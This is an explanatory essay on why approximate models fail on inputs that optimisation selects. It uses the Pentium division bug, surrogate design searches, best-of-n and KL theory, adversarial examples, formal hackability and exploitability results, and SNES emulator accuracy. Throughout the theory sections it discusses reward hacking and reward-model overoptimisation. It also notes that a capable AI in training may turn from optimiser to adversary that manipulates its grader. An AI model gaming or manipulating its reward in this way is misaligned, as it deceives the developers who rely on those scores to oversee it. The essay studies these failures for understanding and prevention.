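# Why approximate models fail on inputs that exploit a system's quirks

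## Models, targets and two kinds of mismatch

An approximate model replaces a real system, or a real standard of quality, that is too slow, expensive or hard to consult. An engineer who wants a quieter fan blade cannot build ten thousand blades, so she fits a formula to a few hundred simulations and has a computer search the formula for quieter designs. A company that trains a chatbot cannot pay people to grade every answer, so it trains a second program to predict the grades. An emulator is software that imitates a computer or games console, which may have gone out of production decades ago, so that programs written for it can run on another machine. The original in each case is the *target*: the real airflow, the human judgement or the console.

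Such models are often right on nearly every input that anyone tries. But when people use a model to choose an input, such as the best design, the best answer or the fastest route through a game, the model and its target disagree on that input more often than the model's record would suggest. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart's remark in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes one way this happens. Outputs in the typical range avoid the extreme failures, but optimising too hard produces outputs outside that range. Inputs unlike those on which people built or tested the model are called *out of distribution*.

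### Quirks, exploits and two measures of error

A *quirk* is behaviour that appears only on rare inputs and is not part of the intended or usual description of a system. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* gives a more exact version for security research. It treats any program as an emulator, possibly a faulty one, of an intended machine that exists only in the programmer's plans. Some states of the real computer match states of the intended machine, and others are brief steps between them. Dullien calls all other states weird. In this account, an exploit drives the program into a weird state and then feeds it inputs that break a security guarantee. Outside security, an *exploit* is more broadly any input, plan or design whose success depends on a quirk, whether or not anyone means harm. For example, a player uses an exploit when they walk through a wall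 because the game checks collisions badly.

The division fault in Intel's Pentium processor of 1993 shows that a quirk can have little effect on the usual statistics. The chip's divider is an approximate model of exact arithmetic, and it picks each digit of a quotient from a lookup table. Five entries in the table held 0 instead of 2. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, puts the rate of wrong answers at one in nine billion for random pairs of numbers. The *average error*, meaning the mean mistake over typical inputs, was therefore negligible, but the *worst-case error*, the largest mistake over all inputs that a search can reach, was not negligible. The chip got 4195835 divided by 3145727 wrong by about one part in sixteen thousand, in a format that should be accurate to about sixteen digits.

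The words "can reach" matter in that definition because an error that is never reached has no effect. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the transistors on the chip, found sixteen missing entries rather than five. The other eleven never cause a wrong division, so they add nothing to the worst-case error. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) proves a limit on the loss from choosing an algorithm by a learned model. The loss is at most twice the product of the range of scores, the number of steps and the error per step, plus any shortfall from the search itself. This guarantee also depends on reach, because the proof needs the error to be small in every state that any candidate algorithm could reach, not just on average over typical states.

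### A thousand designs

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 designs. Each has a *true score* between 0 and 10, which is the score the target would give it, and a *proxy score*, which is the score the approximate model gives it. The two scores match for 999 of the designs. The remaining design is poor, with a true score of 2, but its proxy score is 12. The model's average error is 0.01 points, and its worst-case error is 10 points.

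Someone who picks a design at random hits the error once in a thousand tries, while someone who picks the top-scoring design hits it every time and gets a design worth 2 when the best was worth, say, 10. *Selection pressure*, which is how strongly people or programs filter or search inputs for a high score, can vary between these extremes. A common way to vary it is *best-of-n*, which means drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The faulty design is kept whenever it is drawn, which happens in one round in a hundred with ten candidates, one in ten with 100, and half of all rounds with 500.

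Ordinary testing is weak protection. It measures *held-out accuracy*, which is accuracy on test data that resemble the training data but were not used in training. A random test set of 100 designs misses the faulty one nine times in ten, and the model then has perfect held-out accuracy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about programs that grade language models. A grader's agreement with reference labels can improve while the grader keeps making a class of mistakes too rare to affect the agreement score, and those mistakes can still dominate the outputs that a search selects.

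A model with a larger average error can even lead to a better choice. If the model had added two points to every design, its average error would be two hundred times larger, but a search would still return the best design because the order would be unchanged. If it had instead scored one good design at 3 rather than 9, the search would pass over that design, and the engineer would lose something only if it had been the best of all. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) accordingly calls a model exploitable when it ranks one course of action above another that is actually better. Low prediction error does not rule out such reversals. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, shows that the resulting loss cannot exceed the model's absolute error on the chosen candidate plus its absolute error on the truly best one. In the example, the loss is 8 and the bound is 10,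 and the bound does not depend on the model's accuracy on the other 998 designs.

Real models rarely have only one fault, and a moderate search usually improves results before further search makes them worse. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs, where the output with the highest proxy score is nearly worthless and has a 1 in 200 chance of being drawn. Best-of-n selection first raises the mean true score from 0.31 to about 0.68. As n grows further, the worthless output is selected more often and the mean falls towards 0.10.

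### Quirks in the target and quirks in the model

One kind of mismatch occurs when the target has a quirk that the model lacks. According to Glitch City Wiki's *Emulator behavior differences*, most console emulators are built only to be good enough for playing games, and they commonly get certain features of the Game Boy hardware wrong. A glitch that depends on one of those features works on the console but fails on the emulator.

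In other cases the model has a quirk that the target lacks. A post on the TASVideos forum, *Impossible TASes*, describes a published tool-assisted speedrun, which is a run that its maker builds input by input on an emulator. The run finishes the Atari 2600 game *Seaquest* in under one minute and forty seconds using a glitch that does not exist on the real console, so most of what the video shows could never happen there.

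Searching on the model and searching on the target reveal different mismatches, so a model can pass one test and fail the other. A search on the model finds inputs that the model overestimates, because it keeps whatever the model scores highest (statisticians call the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse). The *Seaquest* run came from such a search. A search on the target, followed by a check of the model's predictions, finds quirks of the target that the model never learned. In these cases the exploit works, but the model predicts that it will fail.

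A search on the model can also run into a quirk of the target by accident. For example, a real Game Boy Color hangs when it meets an invalid instruction. A route containing such an instruction would look sound on an emulator that skipped it, but would freeze the console. Although the quirk belongs to the target, the error is still an overestimate by the model. The search will not find a quirk of the target that would have helped, because the model does not predict the benefit and the search discards those inputs. Developers who train or select AI outputs by an automatic score are searching on the model, so overestimates are their main concern.

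### Four sources of input

How often a mismatch appears also depends on who or what supplies the inputs. In *ordinary use*, people run a system for their own purposes, without looking for its faults. Intel estimated that an average user would encounter the Pentium fault once in 27,000 years, but the fault still became public through ordinary use. The mathematician Thomas Nicely was working with the reciprocals of twin primes when his computer gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441.

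Random tests measure how often a model fails on whatever distribution the tester draws from. Intel ran more than a trillion test cases, according to Microprocessor Report (1994), and the results matched the rate of one error in nine billion. That rate is correct for random operands but a poor guide to others. Pratt subtracted a millionth from each of the integers below 100, divided the results by one another, and found a relative error of at least one in a million about once in every 400 divisions. Tests that designers write by hand have a different gap because, as Pratt points out, nobody writes a test for a table entry that everyone believes no calculation can reach.

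An *optimiser with no hostile aim* searches for high scores, and any error it finds is a by-product. Wahi observes that this doesn't require any understanding of the defect, since keeping the high scorers is enough to concentrate the search on it. The engineer's search over 1,000 designs is an example.

An *adversary* wants the model to fail, picks the failure that does the most damage and tries again after each repair. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, contrast this with the accidental faults of what they call Murphy's computer. They discuss cryptographic protocols, which may consist of only two to five messages. Even so, serious flaws went unnoticed for twelve years in one published protocol and for seventeen in another, which Needham had helped to design. An adversary can also use errors that an optimiser passes over. For example, it can use a model's underestimate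 to get somebody else's good work rejected.

An AI system under training may shift from optimiser to adversary as it becomes more capable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) distinguishes ordinary over-optimisation from active manipulation of the grader. The models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate the grader, and the paper warns that the trends it measured may not hold once models are strong enough to do so.

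### The models and searches of engineering and machine learning

A *surrogate* is a fast model that engineers fit to the results of a slow simulation or experiment. They use it to search for good designs, then test the most promising ones with the slow method.

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. A language model in training counts as a policy, since it chooses the next piece of text based on the text so far.

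In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and changes so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. When an approximate model supplies the reward, training is a search for actions whose results that model scores highly.

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one from 10,000 random plays of a shooting game and trained an agent entirely inside it. The agent found ways of moving that put out enemy fireballs, which no player could do in the real game.

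A *reward model* scores outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to predict which answer they prefer. This method reduces varied, context-dependent judgements to a single number.

An *AI judge* is a language model that grades the outputs of other models according to a written prompt. It is cheaper than a panel of people, but its blind spots and language habits affect the score. Wang and colleagues put automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code, in the same category. Such a checker can assess the final answer exactly and still give full marks to a guess with invented reasoning.

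### Two readings of the claim

The sharpest form of the claim is that approximate models fail *exactly* on the inputs that exploit a system's quirks. This can mean that they fail only on those inputs or, more weakly, that they fail on them far more often than on other inputs.

A single failure in ordinary use refutes the strong reading for a given model. Nicely's calculation on the Pentium was such a failure, since nothing he wanted depended on the fault. The weak reading compares two failure rates, so testing it requires a count of ordinary inputs as well as a list of striking failures. In the example of the 1,000 designs, the rate is one in a thousand for random picks and one in one for a full search. Pratt's divisions show that errors can also cluster on inputs that nobody selected for a high score.

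Either reading is true by definition if "exploit" means an input on which the model is wrong, such as a plan that looks good on the model but fails on the target. Searches on the model should therefore be judged by comparing the model's error rate on *all* the inputs the search returns with its error rate on ordinary inputs. Exploits that people find on the target allow a cleaner test, because they are known to work before anyone runs the model on them.

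### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mathematical results can prove that a search will find certain errors, or that the damage is limited, when their assumptions hold. Only measurement can show whether a particular grader meets those assumptions.

Console emulation is a useful case because anyone with the original hardware can check an emulator by replaying the same button presses on both and comparing the results. However, programmers write emulators by hand from knowledge of the circuits, while reward models are fitted to examples, so failure rates for one do not apply to the other. Speedrunners have also spent years in a determined search for tricks. Their archives mostly hold the tricks that worked, with no count of those that failed, so they are good proof that a mismatch exists but do little to show how common it is.

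Engineers can measure the loss from trusting a surrogate by checking it against the slow simulation or a test rig. The slow simulation is often an approximation too, and the optimisers are not designed to be adversarial.

Machine learning experiments can test the weak reading most directly, because they can raise the selection pressure step by step and record proxy and true scores together. To get that precision, some experiments, including those in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a second reward model in place of human judgement, and a result about two models may not hold for people. Reports from deployed AI systems involve the real target, but they exist only where somebody noticed a failure, and they seldom include the number of runs without one.

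## Theory: why choosing inputs by a model's score finds its errors

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an engineer has several equally good designs, and each has a score that is right on average but contains a random error. If she picks a design before looking at the scores, she can expect its score to be about right. If she picks the design with the highest score, its error is probably large and positive, because the scores differ only in their errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that people who rank options by imperfect estimates should expect the top-ranked option to fall short of its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

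The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates. Suppose every true score is 0 and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard error of 1, so that about two thirds of the scores lie between −1 and 1. The highest score then averages 0.85 with three candidates, about 1.5 with 10, about 2.5 with 100 and about 3.2 with 1,000. This average grows slowly because large errors are very rare under a normal distribution, and even with a million candidates it is only about 4.9.

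The general proof does not assume a bell curve. Call the candidate with the highest true score B and the one with the highest proxy score W. W's true score is no higher than B's and its proxy score is no lower, so the true score minus the proxy score is no larger for W than for B. This difference averages zero for B, because B's proxy score is an unbiased estimate of its true score, so it averages zero or less for W.

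The curse weakens when one candidate is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler's correction to their paper (2007) gives figures for three candidates whose true scores are evenly spaced. When the spacing is one standard error, the best candidate wins 73 per cent of the time, and the winner's score is too high by 0.54 on average. When it is three standard errors, the best candidate wins 98 per cent of the time and the average excess is 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in its simulation.

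An inflated score does no harm by itself. If the designs are equally good, the engineer ends up disappointed, but she could not have chosen better. She can choose a worse design when the model is less reliable on some candidates than on others. Suppose she has 100 worthless designs with noisy scores and one well-tested design with a true score of 1 and no error. The best of the 100 will score about 2.5, so she will almost certainly reject the only good design. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the value one would have expected without it, with a stronger pull on less reliable estimates. This works if the engineer knows which estimates are unreliable, but she won't know that when the cause is an undiscovered quirk.

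### Signal and noise

Candidates usually do differ in quality, and a high score is then a sign of both a good candidate and a lucky error. Write the proxy score as S = V + X, where V is the true score and X is the error. Suppose that V and X are independent and normal, with an average of zero. The expected error of a candidate with score S is

S × Var(X) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where Var stands for the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. To derive this, use a standard fact about normal variables: the best prediction of X from S is a straight line, and its slope is the covariance of X and S divided by the variance of S. Because X is independent of V, its covariance with S is simply Var(X), and Var(S) is the sum of the two variances.

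If the errors vary as much as the true scores do, half of any high score is, on average, error. Measured in standard deviations of the true score, the best of 100 candidates has a proxy score of about 3.5 and a true score of about 1.8. The best of 1,000 has a proxy score of about 4.6 and a true score of about 2.3. A perfect model would have chosen candidates with true scores of 2.5 and 3.2, so the noisy model still achieves about 70 per cent of the possible gain. Both the error and the true score of the chosen candidate increase as the search widens.

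*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same formula and concludes that if independent noise of this kind were the only problem, the true score would always rise with the proxy score. In the paper's experiments the true score eventually fell, so at least one of the assumptions must fail for reward models. Two candidates are the assumptions that the errors are normally distributed and that they are independent of quality.

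### Heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose true scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a candidate has a proxy score of 10. It might have an ordinary true score and an error of 10, or a true score and an error of 5 each. If errors are also normal with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that both parts exceed 5 is about ten billion times the chance that the error alone exceeds 10. Candidates with very high proxy scores therefore have high true scores as well as large errors. Suppose instead that errors have a heavy tail, with a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 candidates, while both parts exceed 5 only about once in 400 million. Almost every candidate with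 such a proxy score has an ordinary true score and a huge error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for a search that keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. If the errors are independent of the true scores and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true score of the kept outputs returns to what it was without selection. If the tail of the errors instead falls faster than any exponential, and true scores have no upper limit, the average true score of the kept outputs grows without limit.

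Even in the heavy-tailed case, the search does no harm beyond the wasted effort. If errors are independent of quality, a better output always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold, so the average true score of the outputs that pass cannot fall below that of unselected outputs. A search can do worse than no search only if the errors depend on quality, as they do in the example of the 1,000 designs, where the only large error belongs to a poor design.

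Dependent errors can spoil a search even when their tails are light. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with true scores between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the model scores all other outputs perfectly. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so an ordinary test for bias would find nothing wrong. But outputs with proxy scores above 1 have an average true score of about 0.74, and outputs with proxy scores above 3 average only about 0.34. Truly excellent outputs are rarer than large errors on middling ones, so the middling ones take over at the top. Raising the threshold further brings the average slowly back towards 1 and never beyond it. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but the middling outputs closest to 1 need the smallest errors to pass, so they come to dominate. Either way,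 the gain stops.)

Quirks produce dependent errors almost by definition, since the error comes from some feature of the input. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, even when they are far too long. A search can then raise the score by adding words, which is much easier than sampling answers until one happens to be overrated by chance.

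### How far selection can multiply an average error

Best-of-n selection raises the probability of any output at most n-fold. It can return an output only if that output is among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times the chance of drawing it once. The mean size of the error therefore also grows at most n-fold, however the errors are distributed. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives exact probabilities that imply the same limit.

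The 1,000 designs reach this limit exactly. With 100 candidates, the faulty design wins one round in ten, so the winner's mean error is 1 point, or 100 times the model's average. If someone instead picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, using a model with an average error of 0.01, the limit guarantees a mean error of at most 0.16, provided she measured the average on the kind of answers she draws from.

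If she instead measured the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), which gives more weight to large mistakes, similar reasoning shows that the mean error after selection is at most √n times that value.

Low error in training does not guarantee a good result after optimisation. Suppose a language model gives the ideal answer to a question once in 10,000 tries, and a reward model scores that answer 0 instead of 1 but scores every other answer correctly. The reward model's root-mean-square error on the language model's answers would be only 0.01.

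Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, covering every method of selecting answers, however much computing it uses. Each method loses at least ¼ × √C × ε compared with a better policy on some combination of target and reward model, where ε is the root-mean-square error and C measures how poorly the original language model covers the better policy's answers. If the better policy always gives one particular answer, C is one divided by the probability that the original model gives that answer. In the example, C is 10,000 and ε is 0.01, so this minimum loss is a quarter of the scale.

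The theorem describes the worst case among reward models with that level of error, and a typical one may do better. Still, a search wide enough to find good answers that occur once in 10,000 tries is also wide enough to find equally rare errors.

### KL divergence

Reinforcement learning has no n to limit it. Training can take an output that the original policy almost never produced and make the new policy produce it every time. Researchers often measure how far training has moved a policy by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For a new policy P and an original policy Q, it is the sum over all outputs x of

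P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence is an average over outputs drawn from the new policy. For each output, one divides its probability under the new policy by its probability under the original, then takes the natural logarithm of that ratio. The average is zero if the policies are identical. If the new policy always gives an answer that the original gave once in 1,000 tries, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

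For best-of-n, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 1.4 nats for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. If a fraction u of all outputs have a lower proxy score than a given output, best-of-n makes that output n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n over the outputs that best-of-n selects, which gives the formula.

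Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing as candidates are added. The formula is close to the true value when every output is rare, as is typical of long texts. With 100 candidates and no output more likely than one in a million, it is off by at most 0.02 nats.

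During training, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to outputs the reward model scores accurately. This is a weaker safeguard than a limit on n, because it restricts only an average of logarithms, so individual outputs can still become far more likely.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the safeguard can fail completely if proxy scores have a heavy tail. Suppose again that the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, so that scores above 10,000 occur once in a trillion outputs. A policy that produces such outputs once in 1,000 tries, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the mean score by at least about 10 points. Its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02 nats, and the other 999 outputs in 1,000 have the same true quality as before. With normally distributed scores, the same change would produce a divergence of about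 50,000 nats. They also prove that relaxing the penalty makes the true score grow without limit if errors and true scores are independent and light-tailed, and true scores have no upper limit.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot texts were roughly normally distributed. The researchers then ran an automated search for strings with extreme rewards. The best string scored about 1.9 points above the chatbot's average, but it was so improbable that using it in 1 per cent of answers would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chatbot's original distribution and add only about 0.02 to the mean reward. Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely in these models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

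If that holds more widely, dependence between error and quality is the likelier reason why true scores fall under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues lean towards this explanation, though they add that other reward models might have heavier tails. Capping the reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but it could create a new mismatch between reward and true value where large values are real. For example, clipped rewards would give a trading program no incentive to avoid very large losses.

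### Rare errors close to ordinary inputs

The n-fold limit is reassuring when errors are extremely rare, because random draws will almost never produce them. But a search that improves an input step by step does not depend on random draws, and in spaces with many dimensions there may be an error close to where it starts.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this with an artificial task. They trained a neural network on 50 million points to tell apart two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. But when the researchers started at a random point on the inner sphere and moved along its surface in directions that increased the network's error, they found a misclassified point an average of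 0.18 away. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

This happens because almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, wherever the equator is drawn. Suppose a network misclassifies 1 per cent of the inner sphere, with all its errors in a single cap around one pole, the arrangement that keeps them farthest from other points. In 500 dimensions the cap still extends down to a height of about 0.1 above the equator, so most points are close to it. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(p)/√d, where p is the accuracy, d is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. By this formula, doubling the distance requires cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

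Another of their experiments shows that training can create such errors while average performance improves. The researchers set up a simpler network so that it classified every point correctly, then trained it further in the ordinary way. The average loss fell, but within 1,000 steps a search could again find misclassified points. Training rewarded greater confidence on typical points, and nothing in the procedure kept rare points correctly classified.

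The theorem covers spheres, and real data are less uniform. For a standard set of images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues could construct a set of errors covering 1 per cent of the images at an average distance of 6.6. A network they trained had an error rate of 0.7 per cent, but its errors lay at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry alone does not force errors to be that close for real images, so better training could move them away. In the sphere task, the search stopped finding errors when there were fewer than 100 dimensions. Reward models take inputs with many dimensions, but whether their errors lie close to ordinary answers has to be tested by experiment.

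### Hackable rewards

The results above bound the damage under various assumptions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxy rewards that are safe under any amount of optimisation. They call a proxy reward function and a true reward function *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

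Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is still incomplete, but it is safe because no two of the eight possible choices of rooms are reversed in this way.

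This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic half the time. The proxy gives the first robot 1 point and the second 0.5, even though the second is worth more to the owner, at 1.5 points against 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Suppose the set of policies contains an *open set*, meaning some policy and every policy reachable by slightly changing its action probabilities. Then two reward functions avoid all reversals only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so each reward function has one fixed direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions have different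 directions, some steps increase one expected reward and decrease the other, and an open set leaves room to take such a step. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent reversals, because those sets also contain open sets.

Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that for almost any finite list of policies and any true reward, some proxy ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. They start from the true reward and change it gradually until it would reverse some pair. Just before the reversal, the two policies must tie, and the reward function at that point is a safe proxy. The result guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but a particular proxy can still be unsafe on a finite list, as the attic example shows.

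### Exploitable world models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends this work from rewards to learned models of an environment. It defines exploitability in the same form as hackability, with the world model and the real environment in place of the two reward functions. The proof needs a different method because a policy's value is not a weighted sum of the model's transition probabilities. An early error in the model changes which states come later, and the effects multiply.

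The new argument uses gradients. The gradient of a policy's value is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises that value fastest. If the gradients of the predicted value and the true value point in different directions at some policy, some small step raises the predicted value and lowers the true one, so the world model misranks the policies before and after that step. If the gradients point in the same direction at every policy, the model ranks every pair of policies correctly. Most of the proof extends this agreement from a small region to the whole set of policies. This is possible because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

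A world model is therefore exploitable on any set of policies containing an open set, unless it ranks all policies exactly as the environment does or either the model or the environment gives every policy the same value. The word "imperfect" in the title refers to this ranking, not to predictions. One of the paper's illustrations uses a world model made by mixing 30 per cent random noise into the true transition probabilities. The model gets every transition probability wrong but still ranks a simple family of policies correctly.

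The guarantee that Skalse and colleagues gave for rewards on a finite list of policies does not fully carry over to world models. The paper describes a task with two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns a point at every step whatever the environment does, another never earns anything, and the third always falls between them. Every possible world model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, so there is no safe model that ranks them differently, as the guarantee would require. This is hardly alarming, since no world model can get the ranking wrong in this task. It is not known whether some simple condition would restore the guarantee.

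### The safe horizon

Exact agreement is too strict a requirement, so the paper also defines a tolerance. A world model is ε-exploitable if it reverses the ranking of two policies and both the predicted and true differences in their values exceed ε. With this tolerance, small reversals don't count, and one can calculate how far ahead a planner can safely look.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions for the next state. More exactly, δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment assign to any set of next states, over all states and actions. The longest safe horizon is

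H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a model error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, (1 − ε)² is 0 and 4ε/δ is 400. The square root is 20, so H is (2 + 20)/2, or 11 steps. H is an effective horizon, which equals 1/(1 − γ) when a planner discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, as planners usually do. An effective horizon of 11 steps corresponds to a γ of about 0.91.

We can check the answer by working out how wrong the model can be about a single policy. In the worst case, the policy really earns a point at every step, but the model predicts a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling into a state where it earns nothing more. Over an effective horizon of 11 steps, the policy's true value is 11 and its predicted value is 10, so the model's error is at most 1 point per policy. For the model to put two policies in the wrong order, with both the true and the predicted gap above 1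 point, its errors on the two would have to add up to more than 2 points, which is impossible.

Longer plans quickly use up this margin. At an effective horizon of 100 steps, the same model can be wrong by about 50 points out of 100. To plan safely at that horizon with a tolerance of 1, a designer would need to cut the model error from 0.01 to 0.0001, a hundredfold improvement for a ninefold longer horizon. In experiments with learned world models, some planners have also performed worse when they searched for longer.

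No tighter formula is possible under the same assumptions, because the paper gives an environment that reaches the limit exactly. The formula is hard to apply, though, because δ is the worst error over all states and actions, and developers normally measure the average error.

### From a misranked pair to a bad result

The exploitability theorems prove less than their names suggest. A model that ranks policies imperfectly must either reverse some pair or get a tie wrong, by treating two policies as equal when they differ in quality or as different when they are equal. The theorems add that, on a large enough set of policies, an imperfect ranking always reverses at least one pair. The two policies in that pair could differ in value by only a millionth of a point.

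The theorems also do not apply directly to language models. A language model can receive vastly more texts than it has weights, so it cannot make most small changes to its action probabilities, and the policies it can represent do not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show with two small examples that infinite sets of this kind may or may not allow a safe proxy. But the gradient argument still works locally. If the proxy score and the true score have gradients in different directions in weight space, some small change to the weights will raise one and lower the other.

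Training may not make that change, because it tends to follow the gradient of the proxy score. A small step in that direction lowers the true score only if the proxy's gradient and the true score's gradient are more than 90 degrees apart. At 60 degrees, the true score still rises, but half as fast as it would if a step of the same size followed the true score's gradient. A proxy that is hackable from the start can therefore be useful for a long time, until training reaches policies where the angle exceeds 90 degrees.

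Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition treats both kinds of reversal alike, and many reversals are harmless. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would give that achievement a low score. They worry more about simple behaviours with a high true reward and a low proxy reward. A policy may learn these early in training, which makes the proxy look trustworthy, and then lose them as optimisation continues.

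A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, is closer to what a developer wants to know. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the model before optimisation. Hacking occurs when the best policy according to the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe even if the robot may act at random, because its best policies clean at least two rooms, while a reference robot that cleans each room half the time averages one and a half. The proxy that counts only the attic is not safe, because a robot that cleans only the attic gets the highest proxy reward while cleaning fewer rooms than the reference robot does on average.

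The two definitions also differ in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues hand-wrote imperfect proxy rewards for nine settings and trained policies on them. Misranked pairs presumably existed in all nine settings, but optimisation led to reward hacking in five.

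## Console emulators: what ordinary games and systematic tests reveal

A games console has a fixed library of software, so people can test an emulator by playing the whole library on it. Programmers wrote those games to run on the console, so playing them measures the emulator's error on inputs that nobody chose for their difficulty. The Super Nintendo (SNES), a console of the early 1990s, is a well-documented case because the developer of an emulator called bsnes published reports on its faults from 2007 to 2020.

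### Shortcuts in emulation

The SNES has a main processor, sound chips and two picture chips, which all run at once. An emulator typically runs them in turns, advancing one chip for a while and then letting the others catch up. Switching more often matches the console's timing more closely but slows the emulator. For years many players used ZSNES, an emulator that was fast but very inaccurate. According to mGBA's *emulation accuracy* (2017), they considered it good enough because most popular games ran well on it.

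The biggest shortcut was in how emulators drew the picture. *State of Emulation II* (near.sh, 2007) explains that the console draws each pixel in turn, but every SNES emulator up to 2007 drew a whole line at once. Drawing by the line means synchronizing the main processor and the picture chips about 15,750 times a second. Drawing by the pixel would have required more than ten million switches a second. The developer of bsnes estimated that on a mid-range computer of the time, the switching alone would take over 1.2 seconds for every second of play.

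An emulator that draws a whole line at a time gives the right picture as long as the game changes its picture settings only between lines. Many games change them slightly late, when the console has already drawn the start of the next line. This often does no visible harm on the console, because the part already drawn may be blank, but the emulator can get the whole line wrong. This is why some emulators showed a flickering line between the two halves of the screen in *Super Mario Kart*.

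bsnes worked around this by drawing each line at one fixed moment partway through, which its developer adjusted by hand until as many games as possible looked right. Moving that moment two clock cycles earlier broke *Battle Blaze*, and moving it four cycles later broke another game. The setting was fitted to the library of games and matched nothing in the console, which doesn't draw a line at a single moment.

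### No known bugs

In August 2007 the developer of bsnes announced that the emulator ran every known SNES game, about 3,000, with no known bugs. Two people from outside the project had tested the games. The claim did not cover the extra processors that some cartridges contain. Earlier developers had changed whatever made one game work without checking the change against the console, so the fix broke a second game, and the fix for that one broke a third. near.sh's *Edge of Emulation* (2020) compares this pattern to whack-a-mole.

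The announcement also argued that no test can show an emulator to be perfect. A thousand people could play every game and still never trigger some event. An error could also be in a part of the hardware that no existing game uses. Even a perfect copy of one console would differ slightly from others, because components such as the crystals that set the processors' speeds vary between machines.

NESdev Wiki, a reference site on the older Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), also gives a theoretical reason. It relates measuring an arbitrary emulator's accuracy to deciding whether a program on a machine with limited memory will ever stop. Following the machine through all its possible states would solve that problem in principle, but there are far too many states, since the NES's two kilobytes of main memory alone can hold 2^16,384 different contents.

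The author expected more bugs to turn up, and within three years they did.

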